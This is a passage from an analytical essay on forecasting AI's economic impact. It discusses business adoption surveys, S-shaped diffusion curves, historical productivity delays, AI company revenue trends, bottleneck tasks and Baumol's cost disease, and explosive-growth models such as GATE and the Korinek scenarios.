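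Changes in wording have made the Census series hard to extrapolate. The Bureau first asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and the share of businesses reporting such use rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025, as Tabarrok (2026) recounts in *AI and Employment*. In November 2025 it began asking about use in any business function, and the rate jumped to about 18 percent. Joining the two series would make adoption appear to nearly double within weeks. In October 2026 the Bureau changed the question again, to comply with an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Willison (2026) notes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that nobody yet knows whether the new wording will change the answers.

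Willison also revisits a September 2025 chart from the investment firm Apollo, which showed AI use among firms with 250 or more employees slipping from about 14 to 12 percent over the summer. This looked like the start of a decline. Under the broader question, the rate for firms of that size rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October. Because the Bureau stopped asking the old question, the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but a lasting decline that began in mid-2025 is very hard to reconcile with the later growth.

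### From having AI to reorganising work around it

Access to AI and some use of it are much more common than intensive use or reorganising work around it. In Gallup's August 2026 data, 49 percent of US employees said their employer had integrated AI. Slightly more, 53 percent, used it at least occasionally, because some people use it without their employer's involvement. Only 32 percent used it at least a few times a week, and 16 percent used it daily.

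Reorganisation is much rarer. In May 2026, 65 percent of employees at organisations with AI told Gallup that it had helped their productivity, but only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that about 47 percent of all employees worked at such organisations at the time, so the 14 percent amounts to about 7 percent of all employees.

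People who use AI regularly may still spend little time using it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 percent of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. If AI doubled their speed during those hours, they would get less than 4 percent more done overall. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 percent over the next three, or a little under half a percentage point a year, which falls between Acemoglu's estimate and that of Aghion and Bunel.

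In McKinsey's data, reorganisation is associated with profit from AI. Tinkoff and colleagues class as high performers the 6 percent of respondents who attribute at least 5 percent of operating profit to AI and call its value significant. Nearly three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, against a quarter of the others. This is consistent with the view that reorganisation comes before profit but doesn't establish it, because the group contains only 92 people, who rated their own success, and profitable companies may find it easier to pay for a redesign.

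The flat 37 percent is also weaker evidence than it looks. It counts organisations with any profit effect, so a company where AI's contribution rose from 1 to 4 percent of profit would change neither the 37 percent nor the 6 percent. AI's total contribution to profits could therefore have grown a good deal between the two surveys. The share of organisations that see any contribution did not grow, even though the share of AI-using organisations that were scaling it up rose from 38 to 44 percent.

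Heavier use has also made cost a constraint. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found that business customers were only weakly sensitive to price. By mid-2026, one in five of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation limited its use of AI because of operating costs. Consumption had grown faster than the price per unit of text had fallen.

### An S-shaped curve with an unknown ceiling

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve. Few firms adopt at first, because few have seen the technology work. Uptake speeds up as prices fall and the first adopters' results become visible, then slows once most of the firms that stand to gain have joined. The standard formula is the logistic curve,

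*A*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *A* is the share of adopters at time *t*, *K* is the ceiling, *r* sets the speed, and *t*₀ is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling.

As with time horizons, it is hard to estimate the ceiling from the early part of the curve, because fast growth toward a low ceiling produces nearly the same early numbers as slow growth toward a high one. The table shows two curves fitted to the first and latest Census figures under the broader question. One assumes that 40 percent of firms will eventually use AI, and the other assumes 90 percent.

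| Share of US firms using AI | Ceiling of 40% (*r* = 0.84 a year) | Ceiling of 90% (*r* = 0.52 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 (fitted) | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| April 2026 | 21.0% | 20.7% |
| October 2026 (fitted) | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| October 2027 | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| October 2028 | 35.8% | 46.4% |
| October 2030 | 39.1% | 67.5% |

In April 2026 the two curves differ by 0.3 percentage points, far too little for the survey to detect. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the rate varied between 17 and 20 percent from December to early May. That is slightly below both curves and may mean that growth has since sped up, which would favour the higher ceiling, but a difference of about a point is weak evidence. By 2030 the two forecasts are 28 points apart. A forecaster could probably tell them apart by late 2028, too late to help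 with a forecast for 2030.

The ceiling can also change. In 1957, the economist Zvi Griliches fitted logistic curves to the spread of hybrid corn across the US and found that both the speed and the ceiling of adoption were higher where the new seed was more profitable. If better AI makes adoption worthwhile for more firms, *K* will rise, and a curve fitted to past adoption will underestimate future adoption.

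Exponential growth in users can slow quickly. OpenAI had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, which is three doublings in 23 months. At that pace it would have had about 2.3 billion by late September 2026, nearly twice the number it reported. OpenAI had also expected faster growth. The Information reported in July 2026 that ChatGPT was still approaching a billion weekly users, seven months after the company's target date for reaching that number.

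Firms' own plans predict AI use a few months ahead better than a fitted curve does. The Census survey asks businesses whether they expect to use AI within six months, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis compared their answers with what happened. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25 percent, and it grew by 14 percent. In late 2025, just over 20 percent of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it by the second quarter of 2026. These plans are of little use for predicting AI use in 2030, since few firms plan that far ahead.

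### Why earlier technologies paid off late

Economists who expect a long delay usually start with the example of electricity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David observed that the first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899. They took roughly two more decades to supply half.

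In steam-powered factories, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners electrified by replacing the engine with one large motor and keeping the shafts, which saved some energy but left the work as it was. The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of production, and stop one without stopping the rest. But they had good reason to delay this change until the old plant wore out. David estimated that the growth in these smaller motors statistically accounts for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing total factor productivity (TFP) growth in the 1920s.

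Computers seemed to repeat the pattern. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", which became known as the *Solow paradox*. In the mid-1990s, US labour productivity growth rose from about 1.5 percent a year to nearly 3 percent, and it stayed high for about a decade. David attributed the delay to firms having to reorganise first. In 1994, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel offered the simpler explanation that computers were still only a few percent of the capital stock, too little to have a visible effect however well firms used them. Both explanations could apply to AI. Few employees say it has transformed their work, and executives use it for 1.5 hours a week.

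Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned the reorganisation argument into a model, the *productivity J-curve*. Suppose a firm with an output of 100 moves 5 percent of its staff from making products to redesigning how the firm works. Measured output drops to 95 with the same staff, so measured productivity falls by 5 percent, although the redesign has value that the statistics omit. If the redesign later lifts output to 110, measured productivity jumps by 16 percent, which overstates the gain because part of it came from the earlier uncounted work. Over time, measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J. They estimated that counting the hidden investment that went with computers and software would put US TFP 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017.

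The J-curve is hard to use in a forecast because it predicts weak productivity figures before a boom, but the figures would also be weak if no boom were coming. The two cases differ in whether firms are making the hidden investment. McKinsey's figures suggest that some are, since a quarter of ordinary respondents report redesigned workflows. But most are not, so a large part of the dip may still be ahead.

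Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, applied this history to AI in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products, and both from adoption and diffusion. Methods can improve within months, but they think the pace of economic effects depends on how fast people and institutions change, which takes years or decades. They expect safety requirements to slow adoption further in areas where errors are dangerous. They drew on a 2024 survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, in which about 40 percent of US adults used generative AI. That use came to 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent.

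Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed the claim. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, they explained that "normal" does not mean unimportant, and that electricity and the internet were normal technologies too. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with several *AI 2027* authors, whose scenario has AI transforming the world within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds what they called strong artificial general intelligence, and that such a system, if it arrived soon, would not be a normal technology. This concession makes the long delay conditional on a forecast of capability. A forecaster who uses the history of electricity to rule out fast growth also has to argue that AI will keep needing people to reorganise around it.

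### Why AI might take less time

Early uptake of AI has been faster than that of personal computers or the internet. The first mass-market personal computer appeared in 1981, and most US homes didn't have one until 20 years later. The internet took about five years to reach the level of use that generative AI reached in two. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) give these figures in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, drawing partly on work by Bick, Blandin and Deming. They attribute the speed to AI's usefulness, its ease of use, and its ability to run on computers and networks that people already have.

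Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the comparison leaves out hours of use and cost. A household that bought a computer in the early 1980s had spent a large sum and probably meant to use it, whereas trying a chatbot takes a minute and costs nothing. They think AI's uptake could be slower than the computer's on a measure that accounts for these differences. The comparison also doesn't test David's argument, which sought to explain why factories that already had electricity gained so little from it. Businesses can start using a technology quickly and still wait a long time for the gains.

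A better argument for fast adoption is that AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, may need less reorganisation than earlier technologies. A factory had to change its buildings because a motor could not do a worker's job. An agent that reads the same email, uses the same software and takes the same instructions as an employee could fit into a firm without the firm changing much. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner called such a system a "drop-in remote worker". He expected firms to take so long to integrate weaker AI that drop-in remote workers might arrive first, making the economic effect sudden.

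Appel and colleagues found that the share of Claude conversations in which the user delegates a whole task rose from 27 to 39 percent in about eight months to August 2025. Among businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software, 77 percent of uses followed an automation pattern. However, the researchers also concluded that complex uses depend on giving the model the right information, and that the cost of modernising data and gathering that information may hold back adoption at some firms. A new employee can find such information by asking around, and an agent that could do the same would remove much of this obstacle.

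In McKinsey's data, the share of organisations scaling up agents rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year among those with revenue of at least $1 billion, but stayed at 22 percent among smaller ones. This suggests that agents still take money and specialist staff to set up. If agents needed little reorganisation, small firms should be able to adopt them about as easily as large ones, since they have fewer systems to connect and fewer people to persuade. This is only modest evidence, because small firms may also have less work worth automating.

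*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, a June 2026 study by Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, tried to measure the gap between what agents can do and what people use AI for. The researchers matched about 790,000 work-related ChatGPT conversations to tasks in the US government's catalogue of occupations. They then generated nearly 5,000 workplace scenarios from nine of those occupations and gave them to an agent running Kimi K2.5. The agent followed the intended workflow perfectly in a larger share of scenarios than the share whose tasks appeared at least four times in the conversations. Somerstep and colleagues conclude that adoption lags behind capability.

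The direction of that result is plausible, and it agrees with Wan and colleagues' finding that people rarely use Claude for most of the tasks where a simulation predicts large savings. But the size of the gap means little. The conversations come from several years and include models as old as GPT-3.5, while the agent dates from 2026, so part of the gap reflects elapsed time. A larger collection of conversations would also push more tasks over the threshold of four. The estimate of capability may be too high, because Kimi also wrote the scenarios and played the user and the software tools, and because a workflow could count as perfect with some details wrong. The agent got only about 60 percent of the required software commands right, and an employer might conclude from these results that much of the "unused" capability is not yet ready for use.

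### Revenue as the quantity to extrapolate

Some forecasters prefer to extrapolate from what customers pay for AI. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter (Wheatley, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, 2026). Revenue grew 1,127 percent over the year, which means it doubled every 3.3 months on average (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026*, 2026). By 31 October, annualised revenue, or *run rate*, had reached about $81 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). That was $10 billion more than a month earlier, and 11,900 customers were each paying over $100,000 a year (TMTPost, *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元*, 2026).

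OpenAI has grown more slowly from a higher base. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put annualised revenue at $2 billion for 2023, $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025, roughly tripling each year. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI said that business customers provided over 40 percent of its revenue and would provide as much as consumers by the end of the year. In August it counted more than two million businesses among its users, according to CTV News.

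Revenue reflects several things that benchmarks leave out. Customers pay less if they have to check every answer and repair the failures, so revenue already reflects unreliability. It also gives more weight to uses that customers value more, and it rises as customers use AI more heavily, which adoption rates don't measure. Unlike a test score or an adoption rate, it isn't capped at 100 percent.

Revenue is also an imperfect measure of adoption. A company's revenue can grow because it takes customers from a rival, and in Ramp's data, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in 2026 as the AI provider that the most businesses pay. Total spending on AI has therefore grown more slowly than Anthropic's sales. Some of the revenue comes from firms still experimenting with AI, or from start-ups spending their investors' money. Revenue also excludes AI that people run without paying a developer, though Carollo and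 colleagues cite Ramp data in which fewer than 6 percent of the businesses covered use the platforms associated with open-source models.

The usual objection to extrapolating a company's revenue is that extrapolation can't predict anything without an account of what causes the growth. Almost any growing company will outgrow the world economy if its sales are extrapolated far enough, and that is no evidence about its product. At twelvefold growth a year, Anthropic's revenue run rate would reach about $1 trillion in October 2027, $12 trillion in 2028 and $150 trillion in 2029. The last figure is more than the world produces, so the trend has to break within three years.

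Anthropic's revenue growth has probably begun to slow. Its quarterly revenue roughly doubled every three months, on average, between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, then grew by 45 percent in the next quarter. If it kept growing by 45 percent a quarter, revenue would rise 4.4-fold in a year and reach a run rate of about $360 billion in October 2027, little more than a third of the figure projected at the twelvefold rate. The company warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026).

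Extrapolating revenue growth has some predictive value over short periods, so the objection that it predicts nothing is too strong. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a revenue run rate of $30 billion, about 300 times the level of three years earlier, or growth of 6.7-fold a year. Extending that rate to the end of October gives about $90 billion. The actual figure was $81 billion, about a tenth lower after seven months. The objection applies fully to forecasts of several years, which are the ones that matter for economic growth.

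Some people who find the revenue record persuasive argue more carefully that growth has to continue at its past pace only until AI revenue reaches a few trillion dollars a year. At that size, they argue, it would be hard to maintain that AI is a narrow tool, because few narrow tools could be worth so much to so many kinds of customer. That is a reasonable test to apply if revenue gets there, but it doesn't show that revenue will. To predict that, a forecaster has to estimate how many more tasks AI will be able to do, how many firms will reorganise to use it, and how far competition will push prices down. Anthropic has committed itself to the view that its revenue will keep growing, since it expects to incur $451.6 billion of its purchase and lease commitments by the end of 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, which is above its present revenue run rate.

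AI companies' sales are a cost to their customers, so higher revenue reflects a productivity gain for those customers only if AI saves them, on average, more than they spend on it. If each dollar spent saves three dollars' worth of work, the net gain is two dollars. On Anthropic's $81 billion in revenue, that would be $162 billion, or about 0.5 percent of US GDP if all the customers were American. A ratio of ten to one would give 2.3 percent. A forecaster can't get this ratio from revenue alone. The experiments that could supply it measure time saved at work, and AI companies' customers are increasingly unwilling to join them.

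## Allowing for the work that AI does not speed up

Even if firms adopt AI quickly and use it for everything it can do, output still depends on the tasks it can't do. An architect's office that draws up plans in an afternoon still has to wait for the building permit and the bricklayers. Permits and bricklaying are *bottleneck tasks* here because AI doesn't speed them up and they limit how much output can rise when drawing gets faster.

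How tight that limit is depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one task can replace another. If the elasticity is 0.5 and a task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to the rest, firms buy about 5 percent more of it, so they spend less on it overall. If the elasticity is above one, they buy so much more that their spending on it rises. Most economists who model AI use a value below one, which means that each task is hard to do without, as when extra drawings don't make up for a missing wall.

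### If half of all tasks became free

Take an economy of many equally important tasks, with workers spread evenly across them and no machines. With an elasticity of 0.5, total output *Y* is the harmonic mean of the quantities *y* of the separate tasks:

1 / *Y* = the average of 1 / *y*.

If every *y* starts at 1, *Y* does too. When AI makes a share *s* of the tasks free and unlimited, 1 / *y* drops to zero for those tasks, so the average falls to 1 − *s* and output rises to 1 / (1 − *s*). However good the AI is, output can't go higher unless the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. If they do, each remaining task has 1 / (1 − *s*) times as many workers, and output reaches 1 / (1 − *s*)².

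For any elasticity *σ* below one, the two limits are (1 − *s*)^(−*σ*/(1 − *σ*)) and (1 − *s*)^(−1/(1 − *σ*)). The table gives the largest possible output as a multiple of today's, and the annual growth if the change takes ten years.

| Elasticity | 30% of tasks free, workers stay | 30% free, workers move | 50% free, workers stay | 50% free, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.1 (1.2% a year) | 1.6 (4.9%) | 1.3 (2.3%) | 2.5 (9.7%) |
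| 0.5 | 1.4 (3.6%) | 2.0 (7.4%) | 2.0 (7.2%) | 4.0 (14.9%) |
| 0.8 | 4.2 (15.3%) | 6.0 (19.5%) | 16 (32%) | 32 (41%) |

Growth of 10 percent a year for a decade multiplies output by 2.6. To achieve that at an elasticity of 0.5, AI would have to make 38 percent of all tasks free if every displaced worker found other work, or 61 percent if none did. That is a lot to expect in ten years, but well short of automating everything.

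The example also shows that a trend of rapid improvement on work AI already does well can continue for years while adding fairly little to output, whereas extending AI to new tasks adds a lot. If AI makes half the tasks ten times faster and workers stay where they are, output rises by a factor of 1.82. Making the same tasks a hundred times faster raises the factor only to 1.98. If workers move to where they are most useful, the factors are 2.3 and 3.3.

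Most of the gains also come late. With an elasticity of 0.5 and workers who can move to the remaining tasks, automating the first tenth of tasks raises output by 23 percent, while going from 80 to 90 percent quadruples it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) uses a fuller analysis to reach the same conclusion, that growth speeds up only once AI has automated the vast majority of the bottlenecks.

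### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that performing a string quartet takes as many players and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day. But the players' wages have to keep up with factory wages, or too few people would become musicians. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and work that doesn't get more productive takes up a growing share of spending. Economists call this *Baumol's cost disease*.

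Work that AI automates therefore takes up a smaller share of spending as it gets cheaper. Suppose AI makes tasks that account for half of all spending ten times cheaper. If the elasticity of substitution between those tasks and the rest is 0.5, their share falls to 24 percent. At a hundred times cheaper, it falls to 9 percent. Under Hulten's theorem, each cost saving counts in proportion to the task's share of spending, so each further improvement in those tasks adds less to the economy.

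The results in the table depend heavily on the elasticity, and there is little evidence for any particular value. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which goes back to a 2019 estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and they report that other estimates range from below one to above one. According to Anthropic, some of the economists who reviewed their draft doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. This is partly a disagreement about the elasticity, because if it is above one, cheaper work can raise demand enough for the occupation to grow.

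Economists estimate elasticities from ordinary changes in prices and wages. Nobody has observed what firms do when the price of half their work falls by 99 percent, so applying the estimates to that case is also an extrapolation, arguably a longer one than extending a time-horizon chart by two years. Given time, firms may find ways around a bottleneck, such as using factory-made walls when bricklayers are scarce, which would raise the effective elasticity. But the last tasks left to people could also be ones that nobody can work around.

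### How a growth model explodes

Models that forecast growth of 30 percent a year mostly do so by assuming that the supply of human workers no longer limits output. The main argument reviewed in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) is that an economy can use its output to build more machines, but it can't produce more people the same way. As capital accumulates, each worker has more equipment to look after, and each new machine adds less output than the last. If AI can do the workers' jobs, a growing economy can also build a bigger workforce, and the diminishing returns go away.

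In the simplest version, capital does all the work. Growth is then

share of output invested × output per dollar of capital − depreciation.

The US capital stock is worth about 3.5 times annual output, so each dollar of capital produces about 29 cents of output a year. If a fully automated economy had the same ratio, invested a quarter of its output and lost 5 percent of its capital to wear each year, it would grow about 2 percent a year. Full automation with today's kind of capital would therefore not produce explosive growth. For growth to reach 30 percent with half of output invested and 10 percent depreciation, each dollar of capital would have to produce 80 cents a year. A computer that does a lawyer's job might produce far more than that, but houses, roads and power stations don't, and a fully automated economy would still need them. The assumption that capital would be productive enough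 is the weakest premise of the simple argument, though AI that made construction much cheaper would weaken this objection.

The other route to explosive growth is through research. More researchers find more ideas, ideas raise output, and a richer economy can pay for more research. This loop has never produced explosive growth because the population grows slowly and ideas get harder to find. In the calibration by Korinek and colleagues, a 1 percent rise in research effort eventually yields about 0.35 percent more ideas. For the loop to accelerate on its own, 1 percent more ideas would have to lead to nearly 3 percent more research. That is implausible while people do the research, but much less so if AI does, because better ideas could make AI researchers both more capable and cheaper to run.

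Research has bottlenecks of its own. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports estimates by Ben Jones and co-authors of what would happen if AI did all research work that involves no physical activity. Output in computer science and statistics could rise as much as 15-fold. In chemistry and biology it would rise three- or fourfold, because people would still have to run the experiments. A fourfold rise in biology would be extraordinary, but it would be a one-time gain rather than runaway growth. Theory doesn't settle whether bottlenecks prevent runaway growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, models linked fields of innovation and finds that such growth remains possible despite bottlenecks, provided that automation moves fast enough.

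Erdil and Besiroglu considered objections including regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow automation. They judged explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but did not think high confidence in it was warranted. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu adds the historical argument that growth was far faster after the Industrial Revolution than before it, and probably much faster in farming societies than among hunter-gatherers. His opponent in the debate warns that a model's simplifications become less trustworthy the further one takes it from what it was built to explain. The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* likewise calls such reports useful thought experiments with limited methods.

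### GATE and its $25 trillion

Epoch AI's GATE model quantifies the capital argument. In the model, investors fund chips and AI research. More computing power and better algorithms let AI do a larger share of tasks, and the same chips then act as a digital workforce whose output pays for more chips.

Andrei Potlogea and Anson Ho, who explained the results for Epoch AI, were surprised by how early growth accelerates. It can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent a year when AI can do between 50 and 70 percent of them. They concluded that people overrate Baumol's effect.

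GATE's setting for bottlenecks corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.61, close to the 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use. At 0.61, making 30 percent of tasks free raises output at most 2.5-fold in the labour-only example, even if all workers move to the remaining tasks. Growth averages 20 percent a year if that increase takes five years, but 3 percent if it takes thirty. GATE's high growth therefore requires very fast automation, which comes from huge investment in the model, rather than weak bottlenecks.

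The GATE model is furthest from the facts on investment. It put optimal spending on AI in 2025 at $25 trillion, about 24 percent of world output. The largest project Potlogea and Ho could compare it with, OpenAI's Stargate, was a commitment of $500 billion. They list possible reasons for the discrepancy, from investors' uncertainty to errors in the model, and say it's hard to identify the main one. They also thought the default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 was extremely unlikely. Erdil, the lead author, has similar doubts.

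In one version of its model, Epoch AI added three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors see a 50 percent chance that automation will stall at 30 percent of tasks, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. Growth in that version still reaches 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks. But investment remains far above what companies actually spend, since the first two obstacles together reduce it only to 15 percent of world output. The model also omits slow diffusion and the separate difficulty of robotics, along with some forces that would speed growth up, such as general productivity gains and AI that improves itself without more chips. Potlogea and Ho conclude that nobody should be confident either way. That is fair, but the model is little help in predicting when growth would speed up, which is most of what a ten-year forecast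 needs.

### Seventy years of weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) start instead from the historical record, asking how much of past US growth came from automation. They call bottlenecks *weak links* because the scarcest task limits output.

Jones and Tonetti attribute most productivity growth since 1950 to automation, though the effect is indirect. A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving and workers hardly do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that, on individual tasks, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87 percent of the growth in private-sector TFP up to 2023 would not have happened, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks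 they already did.

They then simulate two futures in which automation and research speed each other up. If AI continues the private sector's historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060. The two simulations use the same equations and differ only in how fast machines take over tasks.

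That makes the historical rate of automation their most important premise, and it is a shaky one. To find out which tasks firms had automated and when, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". Even a better measurement would describe a period when no machine could write a contract or debug a program. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor puts growth in the paper's fastest scenario at 13 percent by 2040 but expects at least 30 percent by then, mainly from a belief that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. The weak-links argument can't settle this disagreement about AI capability and adoption.

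*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that new ideas in the Jones–Tonetti model improve all tasks, whereas inventors can aim at the bottlenecks, where they can earn more. Baumol's effect strengthens this incentive, because spending on a bottleneck grows as everything else gets cheaper. The point is sound, but inventors have had the same incentive since 1950, so the historical figures already reflect some of its effect. The essay also suggests adding digital workers to the model. Jones and Tonetti already let capital do a task entirely, so digital workers would change the result only if they multiply or improve faster than past machines did.

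### Five things that would have to hold

The economist Ben Moll and Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, accept that AI capabilities are exploding. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026), Moll and Imas nevertheless call growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely, and have bet money on a version of that claim. They regard 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They grant that a standard textbook model can produce an explosion with innocent-looking numbers, and argue that such models need five assumptions, all of which must hold:

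1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates. No messy jobs, scarce physical inputs or goods that people want from other people get in the way.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. Technology itself improves explosively because AI automates research.

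The point about spending is Baumol's. If people who get free legal advice spend the savings on childcare and houses near good schools, growth depends on childcare and land. The assumption about buyers is less familiar, but Korinek and colleagues give it some support. In their extreme scenario, workers' total income in 2030 is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, and the whole gain goes to the owners of capital, whose income rises by 81 percent. Most households would have no more to spend, so owners would have to consume or invest the gain for demand to keep up. The scenario assumes that demand does keep up, without further explanation.

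The weakest part of the argument is the claim that all five assumptions must hold. The same extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth with hardly any contribution from faster research, so a burst of double-digit growth does not need the fifth assumption, though sustained explosive growth probably does. The strict form of the second assumption, in which nothing people want depends on human work, is also stronger than necessary. At an elasticity of 0.5, a decade of 10 percent growth requires AI to take over 38 percent of tasks, not all of them. Cyberattacks would have to destroy about $3 trillion of output to take ten percentage points off the growth of a $32 trillion economy in a single year, which is conceivable. Jones notes that weak links make an economy fragile as well as slow, because damage to a single link, such as the financial system, can be very costly.

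The argument depends most on the assumption of fast, economy-wide automation, and Moll and Imas have a strong case on this point. Office, professional, sales and management jobs make up 62 percent of US employment. Even if AI could do all of that work tomorrow, the displaced workers would have to move into jobs such as nursing and electrical work before output came near the higher of the two limits.

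### What separates 1.6 percent from 32 percent

The three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues show how much a forecast for 2030 changes depending on these disagreements. The paper, which Jones co-wrote, uses the weak-links structure with an elasticity of 0.5. In all three scenarios, AI cannot do physical work.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
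| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Fall in cost when AI does the work | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| AI replaces the worker instead of assisting | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
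| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The GDP gain in the extreme scenario is twenty times that in the modest one. Three inputs contribute about equally to the gap in productivity. In the extreme scenario, AI affects 2.5 times as many tasks, firms use it three times as much on those tasks, and the gain from each use is 2.7 times as large on the paper's logarithmic scale. Only the first input depends mainly on AI capability, so a forecaster who was certain about the capability trend would still be unable to explain most of the range.

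For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affects 14 percent of tasks and that people use it for 10 percent of the instances of those tasks, or 1.4 percent of all work. Reaching 30 percent by the start of 2030 would require that share to double about every nine and a half months. The substantial scenario requires a doubling every 13 or 14 months, and the modest one every 28. The share of US firms that use AI has recently been doubling every 21 months. This measure differs from the share of work, since firms also use AI more intensively over time, but it puts the present pace somewhere around the lower two scenarios. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so today's statistics can't rule any of them out.

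The least plausible input is capital. More than half of the GDP gain in the extreme scenario comes from more equipment rather than higher productivity. That scenario requires a capital stock 56 percent larger in 2030 than it would otherwise be, or about $66 trillion of extra capital, nearly all of it built in three and a half years. This is roughly half of everything the US would produce in the period, on top of ordinary investment. The substantial scenario requires about $16 trillion. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital respond more strongly than five years of saving at historical rates would allow. Their reason is that companies finance computing hardware on a world market and build it within a year or two. When they make capital respond a third as strongly, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario drops from 32 to 21 percent, and average wages are 9 percent below the path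 without AI instead of 10 percent above it. If investors could supply any amount of capital at an unchanged return, the gain would be 43 percent.

Baumol's effect is clear in the extreme scenario's wages. Pay in manual and personal-service occupations is 34 percent higher than it would be without AI, because that work has become the scarce input. Pay in office and professional work is 11.5 percent lower, and nearly one in five of those workers is unemployed. They haven't yet moved into the bottleneck occupations, so by 2030 the economy is still closer to the "workers stay" columns of the earlier table than a long-run calculation would suggest.

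The 15 percent growth rate is also temporary. It reflects how fast the economy moves through the finite stock of office work that AI can take over. Without robots or much faster research, growth would fall back as that work ran out. Projecting the 2030 rate through the 2030s would therefore be as mistaken as extending an adoption curve past 100 percent.

### Why the effect could come suddenly

The discussion so far has treated AI capability as a single quantity. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) distinguish two abilities that could affect the economy very differently. *Competence* is skill at particular tasks, such as coding or writing. *Coordination* is the ability to work with others without losing information or pursuing conflicting goals.

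Their first example is a team of specialists. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores 1 at coding and 9 at writing. By the same harmonic mean as above, each scores 1.8 overall when working alone. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 on each skill, so it scores 5 overall. An AI system that beats every person in an individual test can therefore still perform worse than an ordinary firm, and this won't show up in benchmarks because they nearly always test one system at a time.

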